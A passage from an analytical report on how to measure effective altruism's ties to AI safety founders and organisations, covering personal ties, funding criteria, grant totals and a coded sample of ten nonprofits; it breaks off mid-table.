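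The share of founders who are effective altruists has to be calculated separately from the share of the whole field. Suppose the 2,000 people working on AI safety in 2026 included 600 effective altruists and 100 founders, and 60 of those founders were effective altruists. Effective altruists would then be 30% of the field but 60% of its founders. That could happen if effective altruists entered the field early and hired people from outside the movement as their organisations grew.

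### Marriage and a shared house

Surveys treat friends and partners as routes into the movement, and people arguing about particular founders use them as evidence of a link. The best-known case is that of Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who is married to Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. According to the EA Forum post that accused Anthropic of playing down its ties, Amodei's brother Dario once lived in a group house with Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, while Dario and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

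These facts are good evidence of access. Someone who lives with a leading grantmaker can bring up an idea in conversation, while a stranger has to submit an application. This advantage doesn't depend on what either person believes. It lasts as long as the marriage, but for the housemates it mostly ended when they stopped living together, except where they stayed friends.

Personal ties are weaker evidence of influence, because two people who talk often may not change each other's minds, and an outsider can't tell who persuaded whom. Open Philanthropy had taken on Dario Amodei as a technical adviser, which, if anything, suggests that ideas about AI passed from him to the funder. To show influence in the other direction, an analyst would need more specific evidence, such as an interview in which Amodei credited Karnofsky with changing his plans.

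Personal ties are very weak evidence of belief. People tend to marry and live with those who share their values, so a tie should raise an analyst's estimate somewhat. But some couples vote for different parties, and housemates may live together mainly to split the rent. Daniela Amodei has said that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", which is much more direct evidence about her than her husband's career. Her marriage shouldn't change her code under self-description from "no" to "yes".

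The advisory work was a professional role, so it belongs with past employment, where an analyst can ask what it involved and when it ended. The shared house then adds little. Listing the marriage, the house and the advisory role as three ties between the Amodeis and effective altruism would count Karnofsky three times. None of these facts is evidence about Anthropic's five other founders.

### Was it fair to use the wedding page?

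Nick Laing had quoted the couple's enthusiasm for effective altruism from their 2017 wedding page, which also asked guests to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended. Ben West objected to using the page, which led to a long argument about how much of a founder's life is private.

One user agreed with Laing about the facts but thought ordinary people would find the comparison between a wedding page and a company's public statements "weird and obsessive and mean". Laing replied that most people he knew wouldn't understand presenting yourself differently in public. Another defender of using the page said the complaint was about what Amodei had chosen to tell a journalist, not about her private life, and that the page mattered only because it seemed to contradict her.

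The other main argument for using it was her power. Several users thought the public has a legitimate interest in the affiliations of people who run a leading AI company, but not in those of an office colleague. West accepted that with enough influence, everything about a person is open to scrutiny, and gave Donald Trump as an example. He didn't think Amodei had reached that level, though he conceded that her influence over the long-term future might not be much smaller than Trump's. Another user compared founders to politicians, saying that politicians probably should face close scrutiny, but that it deters many good candidates.

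Both sides had a point, but they were partly arguing about different uses of the page. The page shows that Amodei married Karnofsky, which is only a personal tie. It also contains a dated statement about effective altruism, apparently in the couple's own words, which is a form of self-description and fairly informative about their views in 2017. It doesn't establish what she thought when she co-founded Anthropic four years later.

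Even if everyone agreed that wedding pages were acceptable to use, they would still bias a count, because people look for the pages of founders they already suspect of having links. Analysts who spend ten hours on a famous founder and ten minutes on an obscure one will find more links for the famous one, even if the two founders' histories are identical. A count should use the same searches for everybody, and it would be hard to justify looking up the weddings of 200 people. For most purposes, an analyst could leave such pages out and lose very little.

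### Why indirect links catch nearly everyone

An indirect link runs through at least one other person or organisation. A founder with no direct connection to effective altruism might have a co-founder who used to work at 80,000 Hours, or an investor who once spoke at EA Global. The *Stanford Review* has published chains of association like these. Each connection may be real, but the field is so small that almost everyone has one.

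Suppose a fifth of the people in the field are EA-linked, and a founder has ten professional contacts chosen independently of one another. Each contact has an 80% chance of not being linked, so the chance that none of the ten is linked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The founder therefore has an 89% chance of at least one indirect link. With more contacts, the chance soon approaches certainty:

| Contacts | Chance of at least one EA-linked contact |
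|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Ten contacts is a low number for someone who has raised money, hired staff and published research. The same arithmetic applies to any group that makes up a fifth of the field. If one in five people in the field had once worked at Google, 89% of founders with ten contacts would count as "Google-linked".

People tend to know others like themselves, so a founder's contacts aren't independent, and the links are concentrated among fewer founders. If a quarter of founders move in circles where 65% of people are EA-linked, and the rest in circles where only 5% are, the average contact still has a 20% chance of being linked. Nearly all founders in the first group would have at least one linked contact among ten, compared with 40% of the others. Overall, 55% of founders would have an indirect link, rather than the 89% expected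 if contacts were independent. In the most extreme case, where a founder's ten contacts are either all linked or all unlinked, the figure falls to 20%.

AI safety is probably somewhat clustered. Rose reports that four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for 40–55% of the total impact that respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey attributed to EA groups. But people from different organisations also mix in places such as Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. A founder who rents a desk there may quickly gain many contacts linked to effective altruism without seeking them out.

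Clustering does much less to protect founders from being classified as linked when a chain can have two steps. Suppose a founder in the circles where only 5% of people are linked has ten contacts, and each introduces her to ten more people. If those 100 people are all different, the chance that at least one is linked is over 99%. Her contacts will know many of the same people, but even if she meets only 40 different people, the chance is 87%. A critic who follows chains for two steps can therefore connect most founders to effective altruism, including most of those who have spent their careers well away from it.

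Contacts are more informative if an analyst asks what proportion of them are linked to effective altruism. In a field where a fifth of people are linked, a founder with two linked contacts out of ten is exactly average. If contacts were independent, fewer than one founder in 10,000 would have eight out of ten by chance, so a founder with that many almost certainly moves in the movement's circles. But the analyst also has to list the unlinked contacts, and a writer tracing someone's ties to effective altruism rarely has a reason to mention them.

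## Funding as evidence of a link

Outsiders rely on funding more than on any other criterion when they link AI safety organisations to effective altruism. A published grant has an amount, a date and a recipient, and a journalist can look it up without guessing what the founder believes. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt urges reporters to ask who funds anyone who warns about AI. Reporters can often find this out, but it is harder to say how much money makes an organisation "EA-funded", which funders count as EA, and what a grant shows about the person who received it.

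Grant records also have gaps, and even people who work on grants misremember who received them. Luke Muehlhauser, who posts on the EA Forum as lukeprog and worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, shared a colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies. The list included journalists from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Another user doubted that Open Philanthropy had ever funded Future Perfect, and Muehlhauser checked and agreed that including the journalists was a mistake. The same user had made the opposite error about the Alignment Research Center, thinking it had taken no money from Open Philanthropy when it had.

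### Four rules in one label

"EA-funded" can mean that an organisation has ever received a grant from an EA funder, that such a grant paid for its launch, that most of its income has come from EA funders, or that it depends on them now. In an invented example, a retired software executive with no ties to effective altruism paid for the first year of an organisation that tests AI models.

| Year | Total income | From EA funders | Share |
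|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $200,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 2021 | $500,000 | $400,000 | 80% |
| 2022 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | 90% |
| 2023 | $1,200,000 | $900,000 | 75% |
| 2024 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | 30% |
| 2025 | $1,100,000 | $100,000 | 9% |
| All years | $5,000,000 | $2,600,000 | 52% |

At the end of 2025, the four rules give these answers:

| Rule | EA-linked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any grant ever | Yes | It received grants in five of the six years |
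| Founding grant | No | The executive paid for the launch |
| Majority of income | Yes | EA funders supplied 52% of its income |
| Current dependence | No | EA funders supplied 9% of its income in 2025 |

The result of the majority rule here depends on how the share is calculated and which funders count as EA. Adding up the dollars gives EA funders a majority, but averaging the six yearly percentages gives them 47%. Reclassifying one funder, responsible for $200,000 of the total, as non-EA would lower their share of the dollars to 48%. Current dependence also changes with the date, since the same organisation was getting 90% of its income from EA funders in 2022.

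The "any grant ever" rule is the easiest to check, and it always gives the highest count because an organisation that meets any of the other rules also meets this one. The founding-grant rule is suited to testing the claim that effective altruists founded much of the field. Current dependence is suited to a reporter's question about whether a group can risk annoying its donors, though the percentage is only a rough guide, because a group with two years of savings can cope with losing a large donor more easily than one that spends each grant as it arrives.

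Grant records also need interpretation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, but about $9.7 million of that is matching pledges, which the donor pays only if others also give. Of the $548,000 recommended for METR, $428,000 was a matching pledge. Some grants go to a different legal entity from the one doing the work. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative receives the grant for the ILINA Program, so an analyst who searched only for payments to ILINA could miss it.

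A grant that someone received before founding an organization may count as a link to effective altruism for the founder but not for the organization. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, got a Long-Term Future Fund grant before he started Apollo Research.

### Which funders count as EA

In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* classified the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, by its donors. It named the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy, and said all four had strong connections to effective altruism. Only the EA Infrastructure Fund's name shows its connection, so readers need to know how the other three are linked to the movement.

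Coefficient Giving is the most important funder to consider because it gives the most. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) described work on malaria, farm animals, housing and AI, and claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. It didn't mention effective altruism in the announcement, but said it chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the test effective altruists use. It also funds the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Weiss-Blatt calls it the movement's main funder in an article for Techdirt. Funding the movement doesn't by itself make it an effective altruist organisation, because a foundation can pay for a movement's institutions while doing much else. Most analysts would probably still classify it as one, but they should say whether they are relying on how it describes itself or on where its money goes.

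The Long-Term Future Fund is much easier to classify. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and is part of Effective Altruism Funds. The fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF* describes it as part of the "longtermist funding ecosystem" and says that it helps people move into work on existential risk and supports early-stage researchers outside the major AI companies. It mostly makes small grants, of $5,000 to $200,000. The funder with the clearest link to effective altruism therefore gives relatively little money, but it may reach future founders before they have an organisation that others could fund.

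Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Open Philanthropy helped pay its early running costs. If Longview recommends an organisation and a donor with no interest in effective altruism funds it, an analyst could reasonably record an EA adviser but not an EA donor. Longview also manages funds of its own, so an analyst can't tell from its name alone whose money a recipient received.

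The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a similar structure. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, its notice on an effective altruism (EA) opportunities board, calls it a "virtual fund" that organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide. The donor in its 2025 round was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF has no formal tie to the movement, but in an earlier round, which gave out $9.6 million, most of the money went to applicants with explicit EA branding. In 2025 it recommended $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, about 0.3% of the total. Tallinn counts as an EA funder if any support for the movement's institutions is enough, but on these figures he does not if that support must be a substantial share of his giving.

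Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and the fund's staff resigned that November as FTX collapsed. Few people would object to classifying the fund as linked to effective altruism, given its founder's allegiance and its longtermist priorities. Its recipients are harder to classify, because the fund never paid some of the grants it had promised, and some organisations later gave the money back. An analyst who used the fund's announcements would count all of these recipients as funded.

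One way to handle the disagreement is to report two figures, one for each list of funders. A narrow list would include only funders that describe themselves as part of the effective altruism movement, and a broad list would add those that regularly fund its institutions. Coefficient Giving would be only on the broad list, and because it funds so much of AI safety, the two figures could differ greatly.

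### What the new name changed

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that it had mostly worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but now wanted to advise other donors too, and that people often confused it with better-known organisations. Its mission, method of choosing causes, partnership with Good Ventures and relationship with effective altruism stayed the same, so the new name does not make a founder it funded in 2024 any less EA-linked.

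Two changes affect a count based on grants. The organisation turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join, so a grant from one of them may now include money from people with no connection to Tuna and Moskovitz. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Each fund also has its own list of featured grants instead of the former central database, so checking whether an organisation ever received a grant takes more work.

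Muehlhauser explained on the forum that, before Open Philanthropy was renamed, it recommended grants and Good Ventures or another donor decided whether to pay for them. Good Ventures had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so Open Philanthropy recommended groups doing that work to other donors. An analyst who recorded only Good Ventures' payments would miss those groups.

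### Weiss-Blatt's half a billion dollars

The best-known funding figure comes from Weiss-Blatt, who used public grant data to calculate in 2023 that effective altruism had put a cumulative total of half a billion dollars into organisations working on existential risk from AI. Her map of the recipients covers hundreds of entities, including university labs, nonprofits and blogs. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy alone had given the field $330 million by 2023, about two-thirds as much as Weiss-Blatt's total.

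A later summary put the total at $883 million. In a post on X, saved in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that neither figure included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute therefore accounts for more than half of the revised first total. Its money came largely from one cryptocurrency donation in 2021, and receiving money isn't the same as spending it on AI safety. Adding both the donation and the grants the institute later made from it would count the same dollars twice.

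*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how David Sacks used research by Weiss-Blatt, who had argued that a few donors connected to effective altruism had spent more than $1 billion on efforts to study or reduce existential risk. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Sacks called the spending "propaganda money" that had turned Americans against AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on both. The $1 billion total includes technical research, which persuades few voters. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show how much was spent on public campaigns and that those campaigns changed people's minds.

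A dollar total also doesn't show what share of founders received funding. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was 9% of the $330 million it had given by 2023, but it went to one organisation. The same sum could have funded 300 grants of $100,000 to people starting new projects.

### Current grant totals

Spending has grown so quickly that the 2023 figure is now mainly of historical interest. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026:

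| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

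The bulletin puts the Long-Term Future Fund at about $3 million. Including the smaller funders it lists, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 total alone is more than Weiss-Blatt's original total for all previous years. Both totals are rough estimates that leave out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants and count some money twice, as when one funder gives to another. The 2025 total is at least consistent with Coefficient Giving's estimate that climate philanthropy in 2023 ($9–15 billion) was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which would put AI safety at $450–750 million.

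Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) gives a higher figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025, nearly $490 million out of roughly $840 million in grants. The figure is higher partly because Jacobin counted everything under "long-term and existential risk", which is mostly but not entirely AI safety.

Coefficient Giving's share of the bulletin's total falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to 56% in 2026, even though its own giving more than doubles. The combined share of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, rises from about 2% to 15%. Few people would call either funder effective altruist. If they fund many new organisations, the share of founders who have taken EA money could fall while the amount of EA money keeps growing.

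### The argument from funding to allegiance

People who cite a grant usually want to show more than a payment. They are suggesting that the recipient is on the funder's side. Written out, the argument is:

1. EA funders choose recipients who already share their views.
2. Recipients who depend on the money adopt those views, or stop contradicting them.
3. People who accept the money are working towards the funder's goals.
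4. Therefore, the founders of funded organisations are allied with effective altruism.

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so it has plenty of control over whom it supports. But it may select people for being good at their jobs and worried about AI, as nearly all AI safety founders are. Muehlhauser wrote that his team had spent years looking for promising right-of-centre policy groups and had found only a few. That search suggests the funder did not want only like-minded recipients.

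A grant is also weaker evidence when it comes from a funder that supports almost everyone. Suppose 40 of 100 founders belong to the movement, and the dominant funder supports 36 of those 40 and 42 of the other 60. Then 46% of the 78 funded founders belong to the movement, compared with 40% of all founders, so learning that a founder has a grant barely changes the estimate. A grant from a small fund that supported only ten founders, nine of them in the movement, would be much more informative.

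There is some evidence for dependence. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about AI policy in Washington, quotes a researcher who complained that a campaign by effective altruists was leading policymakers to take existential risk for granted. The researcher stayed anonymous to avoid losing funding. That suggests funding can discourage open criticism, but it plainly hadn't made this researcher agree with the movement. In the forum discussion with Muehlhauser, another user thought Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could cost a group its grant. Muehlhauser's list of outspoken grantees doesn't settle this, because they had criticised AI companies, which a grantee can do without offending the donor.

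The premise about shared goals is the weakest, because funders sometimes pay people they disagree with. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Critics said the grant had helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders answered that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over OpenAI's approach to safety. On the defenders' account, the grant was partly an attempt to change what OpenAI did, which would have been unnecessary if the two had already agreed.

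Funded groups also disagree with one another. Some want to use language models to automate safety research, while others want governments to halt the development of advanced AI until someone knows how to make it safe. Tallinn has funded both sides. He invested in Anthropic, and his 2025 grant round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, favours a halt.

Universities and think tanks are clearer counterexamples. In the same round, evaluators recommended funding for research groups at Cornell, Toronto and Oxford, a centre at the RAND Corporation, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Cornell's $170,000 was for a laboratory that studies responsible AI, a subject closer to AI ethics than to extinction risk. The evaluators who recommended that grant worked on a separate "fairness" track and included Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh,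 who wrote the comparison of safety and ethics papers. Nobody would infer from the grant that Cornell's staff are effective altruists, and it isn't obvious why the same inference would be safe for a small nonprofit.

Critics reasonably reply that a dominant funder can shape a field without changing anyone's mind. For example, 100 people might have plans for new organisations, 50 concerned with extinction and 50 with fraud and discrimination. If a funder supports 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and the rest give up, the field becomes 80% concerned with extinction even though no grantee's beliefs have changed. Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate how much Open Philanthropy's money mattered, because it let the organisation express its strategic preferences through so many channels.

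Weiss-Blatt's claim that the field is "top down" and not a grassroots movement is best read as a claim about donors' influence. It could be true even if no founder had ever called themselves an effective altruist. To test it, a researcher would need to know which projects the funders rejected and whether those projects went ahead anyway, which lists of grants don't show. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggested. He also said that the agreement of some rich people wasn't an argument against the risk. That second point is correct, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's claim, because a few donors could have shaped the field even if its views on AI are right.

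### The AI Impacts survey

Funding can raise a suspicion of a link that other evidence has to settle, as in the dispute over a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation. AI Impacts sent the survey to about 20,000 AI researchers and received 2,778 responses. Half of respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers thought effective altruism might have influenced the questions.

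The more specific objections were about the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions had an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, noted that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main AI ethics conferences.

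These criticisms would be just as strong if a bank had paid for the survey, and the funding wouldn't make fair questions unfair. Knowing who paid does give readers a reason to check the wording and the sample. Another team could then ask the same researchers differently worded questions to see how much the answers changed.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, thought that criticism of the group as effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people thought. AI Impacts meets the "any grant ever" rule on the evidence in the article. The article doesn't give the proportion of AI Impacts' income that came from EA funders or identify who paid for its launch, so its code under the other three rules is "unknown".

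### Grants and investments

People often describe both grants and investments as "EA money", particularly when they discuss Anthropic. A grant is a gift, usually with conditions about how the recipient uses it, while an investor buys part of a company and hopes to make a profit. Anthropic's early investors included three of the movement's best-known donors. Tallinn led the company's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in 2022.

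These investments are good evidence that wealthy donors close to the movement thought Anthropic was worth backing, but weaker evidence about its founders. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested in the first round, and nobody concludes that Anthropic's founders share his politics. Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor and then the first investor in DeepMind, but people rarely call either organisation "Thiel-linked". Bankman-Fried's money also arrived the year after Anthropic was founded, so it was not founding money.

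When founders can choose their investors, their choice can be evidence of shared goals. Tallinn has said that Anthropic could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps on better terms. In his view, the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to strongly influence their early strategy. If he is right, they accepted his money partly because of what he cared about. That is a better reason to suspect shared goals than the investment alone, though Tallinn's account of the founders' motives is second-hand.

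Unlike a past grant, which stays on the record, an investment can end when the investor sells the stake. After FTX went bankrupt, the people winding it up sold its Anthropic shares to repay creditors, so Bankman-Fried's companies no longer own any of Anthropic. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares, and owning some no longer indicates a relationship with the company.

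Profits from an investment can also return to the movement. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* describes a *Financial Times* article arguing that well-placed investments in AI had revived effective altruism after Bankman-Fried's downfall. If an early investor sells Anthropic shares and gives the proceeds to a new AI safety group, Anthropic's success has helped fund the movement's work. An analyst could record the new group as EA-funded, but the gift is not evidence of why Anthropic's founders started their company.

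## One sample of organisations counted by different rules

Analysts can classify the same organisation differently depending on whether they look at its funding, jobs, conference talks or self-description. Of the ten largest independent technical nonprofits in McAleese's 2025 tables, between 0% and 60% count as EA-linked on the evidence below, depending on which of five criteria is used. This small sample is meant to illustrate the method, not to estimate the share for the whole field.

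### Choosing the ten

"Technical" here means that McAleese put the organisation in his technical table. "Independent" excludes government institutes, company teams and university groups, including some of his largest entries, such as the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The sample consists of the seven remaining nonprofits with 15 or more staff and three with 10 staff each.

Small decisions affected the last few places in the sample. MIRI also has 10 staff in the technical table, but it is excluded because McAleese records its technical work as closed in 2024. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has 5 staff in the technical table and 20 in the non-technical one. Adding the two figures would make it the third-largest nonprofit and remove one of the three with 10 staff from the sample.

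None of the ten is known to have closed, though the evidence is more recent for some than for others. Apollo Research was publishing new work in October 2026, while the latest dated source used here for Apart Research is McAleese's own listing from September 2025.

Apollo is no longer a nonprofit, however. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity it had legally operated under, to become a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its research to grow and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. Apollo stays in the sample because the list dates from 2025, but anyone drawing the same sample today would have to replace it.

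Identifying the founders also takes some judgement. METR's *Beth Barnes* names Barnes as its founder, and Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI systems, names Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo. Nate Thomas co-founded two of the ten organisations, Redwood Research (according to its *Nate Thomas*) and the research centre Constellation (according to *Nate Thomas* in The Org, a business directory).

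MATS names Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith as co-founders of both MATS and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Kidd did not start the MATS training programme. In *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, victor-w (2021) reported that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative was already running a trial of it in late 2021. But the organisation in this sample is the research nonprofit that Kidd now helps to lead, and he is counted as a founder because it calls him a co-founder. An analyst who dated MATS from the Stanford trial would need a different list of founders.

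The search for founders did not cover Apart Research, FAR.AI or LawZero. LawZero's website has a biography of METR's founder, *Beth Barnes*, but it doesn't call her a founder of LawZero.

### The coding rules

An organisation gets a "yes" if a public source shows that it, or at least one of its founders, meets the criterion. A "no" needs a source showing that it doesn't. Everything else is "unknown", which means that the sources cited here don't settle the question, not that no record exists. The five criteria are:

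- Self-identification: a founder has said in their own words that they are or were an effective altruist.
- Participation record: a founder has signed the 10% Pledge, spoken at EA Global or helped to run an EA group. A forum account or podcast interview isn't enough.
- Earlier work: before starting the organisation, a founder worked for or advised an institution of the movement or one of the funders below.
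- Founding grant: an EA funder supported the organisation itself in the calendar year it was founded.
- Any grant ever: an EA funder has supported the organisation itself at any time.

"EA funder" follows the broad list, which includes Coefficient Giving under either of its names, Effective Altruism Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### What the public records show

METR gets a "yes" for participation because Barnes spoke at EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area, when her team was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Her talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), explained why testing models might reduce existential risk. Neither her interview with 80,000 Hours nor her appeal for donations to METR on the EA Forum, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, would have been enough alone. MATS and LISA also get a "yes" because Kidd helped to run an effective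 altruism group at the University of Queensland.

No founder clearly meets the self-identification criterion. Barnes comes closest, because the description published with her talk says she "got into EA via Givewell and Giving What We Can around 2014". She may have written it herself, but it is in the third person, and getting into effective altruism isn't quite the same as calling yourself an effective altruist. BlueDot Impact's account of how effective altruism redirected Kidd's career has the same weakness. Every founder is therefore "unknown" on this criterion.

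The Org's *Christian Smith* lists Smith's earlier work at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he coordinated events and worked on projects to build the movement. That gives MATS and LISA another "yes". Transluce gets a "yes" through Steinhardt. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* says he "worked for" Open Philanthropy, while Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* calls him a technical adviser to it, and the rule accepts either role.

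Barnes's earlier work is a borderline case. Her biography mentions DeepMind and OpenAI, neither of which counts. As a student at Cambridge, she also founded Future of Sentience, a society concerned with improving the long-run future, according to *Beth Barnes*, a page from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The society's aim sounds longtermist, but the page doesn't mention effective altruism, so METR's code is "unknown".

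The clearest founding grant is Apollo's. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records $1,535,480 for startup costs in June 2023. Three other organisations received support in the year they were founded:

- FAR.AI got $625,000 for general support in December 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI*.
- Redwood got $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, an entry in an online reference that collects grant data.
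- Apart also received support in December 2022, which Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* mentions in its entry for a later grant.

A December grant could have arrived months after an organisation opened. If the rule required a grant expressly for starting up, only Apollo would certainly meet it, and the count would fall from four to one.

METR's founding grant is hard to identify because METR began inside another organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* records a grant of $1.25 million over two years to that organisation in November 2022. Some of the money may have paid for Barnes's team, which would support a "yes". But METR describes money from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as its first "institutional-scale" funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. Treating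 that as the founding grant would support a "no". Neither record establishes who funded METR when it became independent in 2023, so the code is "unknown".

The four organisations with founding grants meet the "any grant ever" criterion by definition. METR meets it because it lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. If only Coefficient Giving and Effective Altruism Funds counted, METR would be "unknown". The "yes" for MATS is the weakest in the sample because Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists a $23.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy in May 2025 but marks the entry as having failed a source check.

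Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000 for Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley. The grant counts as a link for Steinhardt but not for Transluce, which is a separate organisation.

| Organisation | Staff | Founders | Self-identification | Participation | Earlier work | Founding grant | Any grant ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 40 | Not searched | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
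| METR | 31 | Barnes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| MATS | 20 | Kidd, Smith | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Apollo Research | 19 | Hobbhahn | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Constellation | 18 | Thomas | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| FAR.AI | 15 | Not searched | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Transluce | 15 | Steinhardt, Schwettmann | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
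| LawZero | 10 | Not searched | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| LISA | 10 | Kidd, Smith | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redwood Research | 10 | Thomas | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Share with a "yes" | | | 0% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |

The table has no "no" entries because public records mostly document things that happened. A funder publishes the grants it made, for example, but nobody publishes which conferences a founder didn't attend. Some of the unknown grants may well exist, since Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*.

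If an organisation publishes complete funding records, an analyst can rule out a large grant from any funder not listed. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, for example, lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with the donor, month and amount. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, but doesn't give the amount from each, so an analyst couldn't use it to test whether EA funders supplied most of the money.

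### Why ten cases can't describe the field

Even if these ten organisations had been picked at random from a large field, six "yes" codes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true share. But the ten are the largest nonprofits on the list. Grants pay for staff, so choosing organisations by size probably favours those that a rich donor has already supported. The share could easily be lower among smaller groups.

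The percentages also depend on which organisations are in the sample. Leaving out Apollo without replacing it would lower the founding-grant share from 40% to 33%. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so adding it in place of LawZero or LISA would raise the "any grant ever" share from 60% to 70%. Adding it in place of Redwood would leave the share at 60%. LawZero, LISA and Redwood each have 10 staff, so ranking by size doesn't determine which one to remove.

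### Combining criteria with "any" and "all"

Writers often combine several kinds of evidence. An "any" rule counts an organisation if it meets at least one criterion, while an "all" rule requires it to meet every one. The table adds the criteria one at a time and counts only documented "yes" codes.

| Criteria included | Meets any of them | Meets all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Any grant ever | 6 | 6 |
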